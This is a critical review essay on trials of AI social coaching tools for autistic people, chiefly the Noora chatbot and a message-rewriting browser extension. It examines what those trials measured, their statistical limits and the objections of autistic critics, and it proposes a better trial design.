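The trial had 30 autistic participants aged 11 to 35, 26 of them male. All could hold a conversation. A specialist in autism or special education first chatted with each of them by video for about 20 minutes and mentioned at least three pieces of bad news and two of good news. The researchers counted how many of these remarks got an empathetic reply, and excluded anyone who scored above 60 percent. To count as empathetic, a reply had to be relevant and either show understanding or offer support. For example, "Bummer" counted as a reply to "I had the worst day today", but "Everyone has bad days. It's no big deal" didn't.

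Fifteen people then used Noora for about four weeks, with a target of 200 exercises, while the other 15 waited. In a second conversation with new remarks, the Noora group's average share of empathetic replies rose from 17 to 51 percent, while the waiting group's went from 29 to 31 percent. In a conversation with the minimum of five remarks, the Noora group's increase would be from fewer than one empathetic reply to about two and a half. Two participants in the Noora group went from 20 to 100 percent, but about a third of the group improved only a little.

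Within the app, 10 of the 14 participants who had done enough exercises scored higher on their last 50 than on their first 50, by an average of about 13 percentage points. This shows only that people got better at meeting Noora's standards, so it matters less than the conversations, which are the trial's main strength. Most tests of PEERS, the friendship course, relied on reports of progress from participants or their parents, whereas Koegel and colleagues recorded what people said to another person. In 28 of the 30 final conversations, the other person didn't know whether the participant had practised.

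The comparison between the groups is weaker than in a fully randomised trial, because two-thirds of the final Noora group joined after the original draw. A technical fault meant that the first ten people assigned to Noora saw some statements that didn't call for empathy, so the researchers replaced those people with ten others. They say they matched the replacements to the waiting group in the order in which people finished, but the replacements may still have differed from the waiting group in ways that nobody measured.

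The Noora group started 12 points below the group that waited and finished 20 points above it, so it improved by about 32 points more. The difference in improvement seems the fairer figure, since the people who waited hardly changed, but a buyer should see both. The paper gives the Noora group's average gain as 37.67 points, although its before and after averages differ by only 34.27. This discrepancy doesn't overturn the result, but Stanford HAI repeats the larger figure, rounded to 38 percent.

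### What Noora probably taught

Noora's users labelled the tone of its statements correctly 93 percent of the time, so they could generally tell good news from bad. Some could also produce the replies it was designed to teach. One participant gave empathetic replies to only 20 percent of the remarks in the first conversation, but got 88 percent of the first 50 exercises right. In the second conversation, this participant was one of two who replied empathetically to every remark.

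The most likely explanation is that Noora prompts users for an empathetic reply, while in a conversation they have to notice for themselves that a remark about a headache calls for a response, and have one ready before the subject changes. Two hundred exercises could plausibly make them quicker at this. That is useful to someone who wants it, but it is a habit of speech, and calling it empathy misdescribes both what is taught and the person learning it.

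Stanford HAI announced the trial with a headline about "teaching empathy". Stanford University's news site ran almost the same text under a more accurate title, *AI social coach offers support to people with autism*. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a September 2026 review, repeats the mistake in the research literature. It lists the trial as evidence that AI improves emotional regulation and says that participants learned to recognise other people's emotions. The trial didn't measure emotional regulation, and its participants could mostly recognise the emotions already.

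### Three interns with different starting dates

In a later study, three autistic interns at a hospital, aged 19 to 22, used Noora before or after their shifts three days a week (Dolan, 2026, *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*). Their job coaches started brief conversations with them, in person or by phone, mentioned things such as having made a mistake or feeling overwhelmed, and recorded how the interns replied.

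The study had its three interns start using Noora on different dates instead of using a separate comparison group. Researchers call this a multiple-baseline design. If a friendlier supervisor had arrived in March, all three interns might have improved then. If each improves only after his own start date, Noora is the more likely cause.

All three interns improved soon after they began. The first had replied with empathy about half the time, and afterwards scored between 75 and 100 percent. The second rose from an average of 29 percent to consistently high scores. The third, whose replies had been brief and literal, improved markedly only once he could dictate to Noora instead of typing, and eventually reached 90 percent. His case suggests that having to type can keep someone from benefiting from a coach, and an average over a large group would hide this.

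The design provides good evidence that Noora changed what these three people said to their job coaches, but it can't show how many other interns would benefit. Job coaches are paid to support the interns, so conversations with them don't show whether anyone in the hospital found the interns easier to work with, or whether the interns enjoyed their breaks more.

### The blogger's objection and the developers' reply

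The autistic blogger behind Autism Answers Back objects to Noora's narrow definition of empathy and thinks the researchers' model answers follow mainstream American style. According to the post, the trial didn't examine whether conversations felt better to the participants, whether their partners understood them better, or whether anyone became less lonely or more respected. The blogger proposes a version of Noora that would train both sides, include model answers by autistic people, and let users choose which style to practise.

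In their defence, Koegel and colleagues report that 51 of 53 people said they wanted to improve their socialising, and the researchers excluded two adolescents who didn't agree to take part. Before the trial, 20 autistic adolescents and adults tried Noora, and the team changed the feedback and some of the statements in response. They also discuss the double empathy problem, accept that many autistic people would prefer accommodation to training, and point out that Noora approves many different replies. After the trial, 10 of the 15 users said they had enjoyed using Noora, none disliked it, and 14 would recommend it.

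These facts rebut the charge that the researchers imposed the training on unwilling people, but not the charge about the definition. Someone can want to get better at conversation without agreeing that "It's no big deal" is a failure, and people who test a finished exercise have less influence over it than people who write its rubric. The accepted replies vary only within limits. "Bummer" and "That stinks" are worded differently but do the same thing, and practical reassurance, which some people offer as comfort, isn't accepted.

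The blogger goes too far in calling the result "mimicry". A participant who already knew that a broken shoulder was bad news and then learned to say "I'm so sorry to hear that" may have been expressing something he had felt all along. The trial can't show whether he was, because nobody asked him what he felt.

The objection about missing outcomes is the most damaging because it rests on the developers' own standard. Koegel and colleagues justify Noora by citing loneliness and unemployment among autistic people, but acknowledge that they didn't measure Noora's effect on relationships or work. Their survey of users' confidence had mixed results. The number of Noora users who felt "very confident" about responding to other people's good or bad fortune rose from two to four, while the number who felt "insecure" stayed at three.

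The researchers could easily have measured the partner's experience too. They had recordings of every conversation, so they could have played strangers clips from before and after practice, in random order, and asked which person they would rather talk to. This would have tested the rubric's assumption that other people value these replies, though it still wouldn't show whether the participants had a better time.

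For now, the trial shows only that four weeks of drill probably made these 15 people more likely to say something sympathetic to a friendly professional soon afterwards. A school or employer that buys Noora to reduce loneliness or help people keep jobs may reasonably hope that it will, but the trial hasn't shown that it does.

### A communication aid with partners who answered back

*Using natural language processing to support digital communication* (Algahtani, 2026) involved conversation partners more directly. Sixteen autistic people aged 15 to 28 used a browser extension that checked the tone, intent and complexity of their messages and suggested changes, which took effect only if they clicked "apply". Each had a neurotypical partner of similar age and education, and every week the pairs worked through set situations, including formal emails, casual chats and emotional disagreements.

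Over eight weeks, trained raters' scores for message clarity rose from 3.12 to 3.89 out of 5, and users' anxiety about communicating fell from 4.8 to 2.5 out of 7. The partners' average rating of how easy the messages were to understand rose from 3.04 to 3.76. However, the paper gives the same two figures for "message appropriateness", which it treats as a separate outcome, so it isn't clear that the partners' ratings are an independent result.

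The study had no control group, and Algahtani accepts that it can't show that the tool caused the changes. The pairs had also been writing to each other for weeks, and most people understand a correspondent better by the eighth week, with or without software. To separate the tool's effect from familiarity, a trial should bring in a new partner for the final conversation.

Unlike Noora, the tool in Algahtani's study is used during conversations, so when it is on, the person and the software produce a clearer message together. That may be all the user wants, as with a spellchecker, but a developer who claims that users *learn* has to test them with the tool off. In the two weeks after the study's main period, clarity slipped only to 3.71, and anxiety rose to 3.1, still well below where it started. One user reported starting to notice problems of tone when the tool wasn't active.

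Half of the users wrote rules to override the suggestions in some situations, such as chats with close friends. One said, "With my professor, essential. With my best friend, I turned it off." In a trial that measured only average use, turning it off would look like poor engagement, but it may be a sign that the person is deciding for herself where to adapt.

### The same gaps in other trials

The gaps in the evidence on Noora are common in this field. *AI-Driven Interventions* covers 24 randomised trials of AI tools for people with autism, ADHD and other conditions. Most had no long-term follow-up. Their outcome measures also differed, with some testing skills close to the training and others measuring daily life. Few trials reported harmful effects, but most hadn't checked for them systematically, so the reviewers draw no conclusion about safety. They still conclude that AI tools "effectively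 improve" many skills, which is more than these trials can support.

Reviews of digital tools for autistic children and teenagers, not all of which use AI, find similar problems. *Efficacy of gamified digital health interventions for children and adolescents* rates 11 of 21 randomised trials at high risk of bias and only one at low risk. *Effectiveness of Digital Health Technologies in the Management of Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports samples of 15 to 117 people and few programmes longer than three months. In the longer trials, people often used the tools less as time went on, a decline that a four-week trial of a coach would miss.

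Human-led programmes don't necessarily have better evidence. *The Use of the Clinical Global Impressions Scale in Psychosocial Interventions* covers 22 studies of autism programmes that used one common rating scale, and the largest had 83 participants. Holopainen, de Veld and colleagues (2018) ran a larger trial, with 135 autistic children, in *Does Theory of Mind Training Enhance Empathy in Autism?* They also scored how the children responded to another person's feelings. The trained children improved more than those on a waiting list.

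### How many people a trial needs

Researchers often express the size of an effect in standard deviations. For a trial with two equal groups, a convenient approximation is:

*people per group ≈ 16 / (effect size)²*

A trial needs about 16 / d² people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, where d is the effect size in standard deviations. An effect of one standard deviation needs about 16 people per group, and an effect of half a standard deviation needs about 16 / 0.25 = 64, so halving the effect quadruples the number of people required.

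With 15 people per group, the Noora trial could reliably detect only an effect of about one standard deviation or more, which was roughly 25 points for improvements in its conversation scores. A coach that truly added 12 points would probably have looked ineffective in a trial of this size, although some users might have been glad of the gain.

Small trials can also make an effect look too big. With 15 people per group, a difference has to reach about three-quarters of a standard deviation to count as significant. If the true effect is half a standard deviation, the result will either fall short of significance or overestimate the effect. By the paper's figures, the Noora group improved by 35 points more than the other group, which is easily significant. But a rough 95 percent interval runs from about 16 to 54 points, so Noora's true benefit could be moderate or very large.

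Developers should check sample-size calculations before they recruit anyone. Algahtani writes that 54 participants would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. But a before-and-after study, which compares each person with themselves, needs approximately 8 / (effect size)² participants, which is 200 for an effect of that size.

### A trial that could answer the critics

A better trial of a workplace coach might recruit 160 autistic adults who want help with conversation. If a fifth drop out, 128 remain, or 64 per group.

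Half the participants would use the coach. The others would spend the same time with a chatbot that looks the same and talks with them about their working day, but doesn't grade or correct them. This gives both groups similar attention, as the second course did in the Dutch PEERS trial. It also helps make their expectations similar. *The Effect of Virtual Reality–Based Social Cognitive Training for Autistic Adults*, the protocol for a large trial, lists as a limitation that people may improve because they expect the technology to work.

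Before the random draw, each participant would choose a goal and describe what partial and full success would look like. One might want to get through a team lunch without dreading it, and another to stop colleagues from misreading her emails. The researchers would then measure:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| The user's own goal | An assessor who doesn't know the groups compares what happened with the description written at the start |
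| Understanding | After talking to someone new, each person writes down what the other meant or wanted, and the other marks it |
| Rapport | Both people rate the conversation, without seeing each other's ratings |
| Masking and fatigue | Short questions on a phone several times a day, for a week before the training and a week after |
| Loneliness | A standard questionnaire before the training and at follow-up |
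| Lasting change | All of these again after six months, with the coach switched off |

The new conversation partners should include both autistic and non-autistic people, because a coach might help users with one group and make them more awkward with the other. None of the partners should know who used the coach. The double empathy experiments measured rapport in such pairs, and so did Jameson and Bean (2025) in *Implications of Linguistic Convergence and Divergence*, which studied whether people build rapport as their language grows more alike. Since the users also give ratings, the table will show whether only their partners see an improvement.

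The researchers should name one main outcome in advance, and the best choice is whether users reach their own goals. With six unrelated outcomes, each tested at the 5 percent threshold, a useless coach would have about a one-in-four chance of appearing to improve at least one. The researchers should also decide beforehand how large a rise in masking or fatigue would count against the coach. If its users reach their goals more often than the comparison group but are noticeably more tired in the evenings, averaging the two results into a single score would hide the trade-off that new users most need to know about before they start.

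Few small companies can afford 160 participants and a six-month follow-up. They could borrow the interns' design instead, with perhaps eight users who start in randomly chosen weeks. Each would set a goal, have a short conversation with a different volunteer every week, and report how tiring it was. Within a few months, this could show that users were scoring higher in the app while their conversations stayed the same, which would give the developer a reason to change the lessons before selling them. It wouldn't show how well the coach works for people in general.
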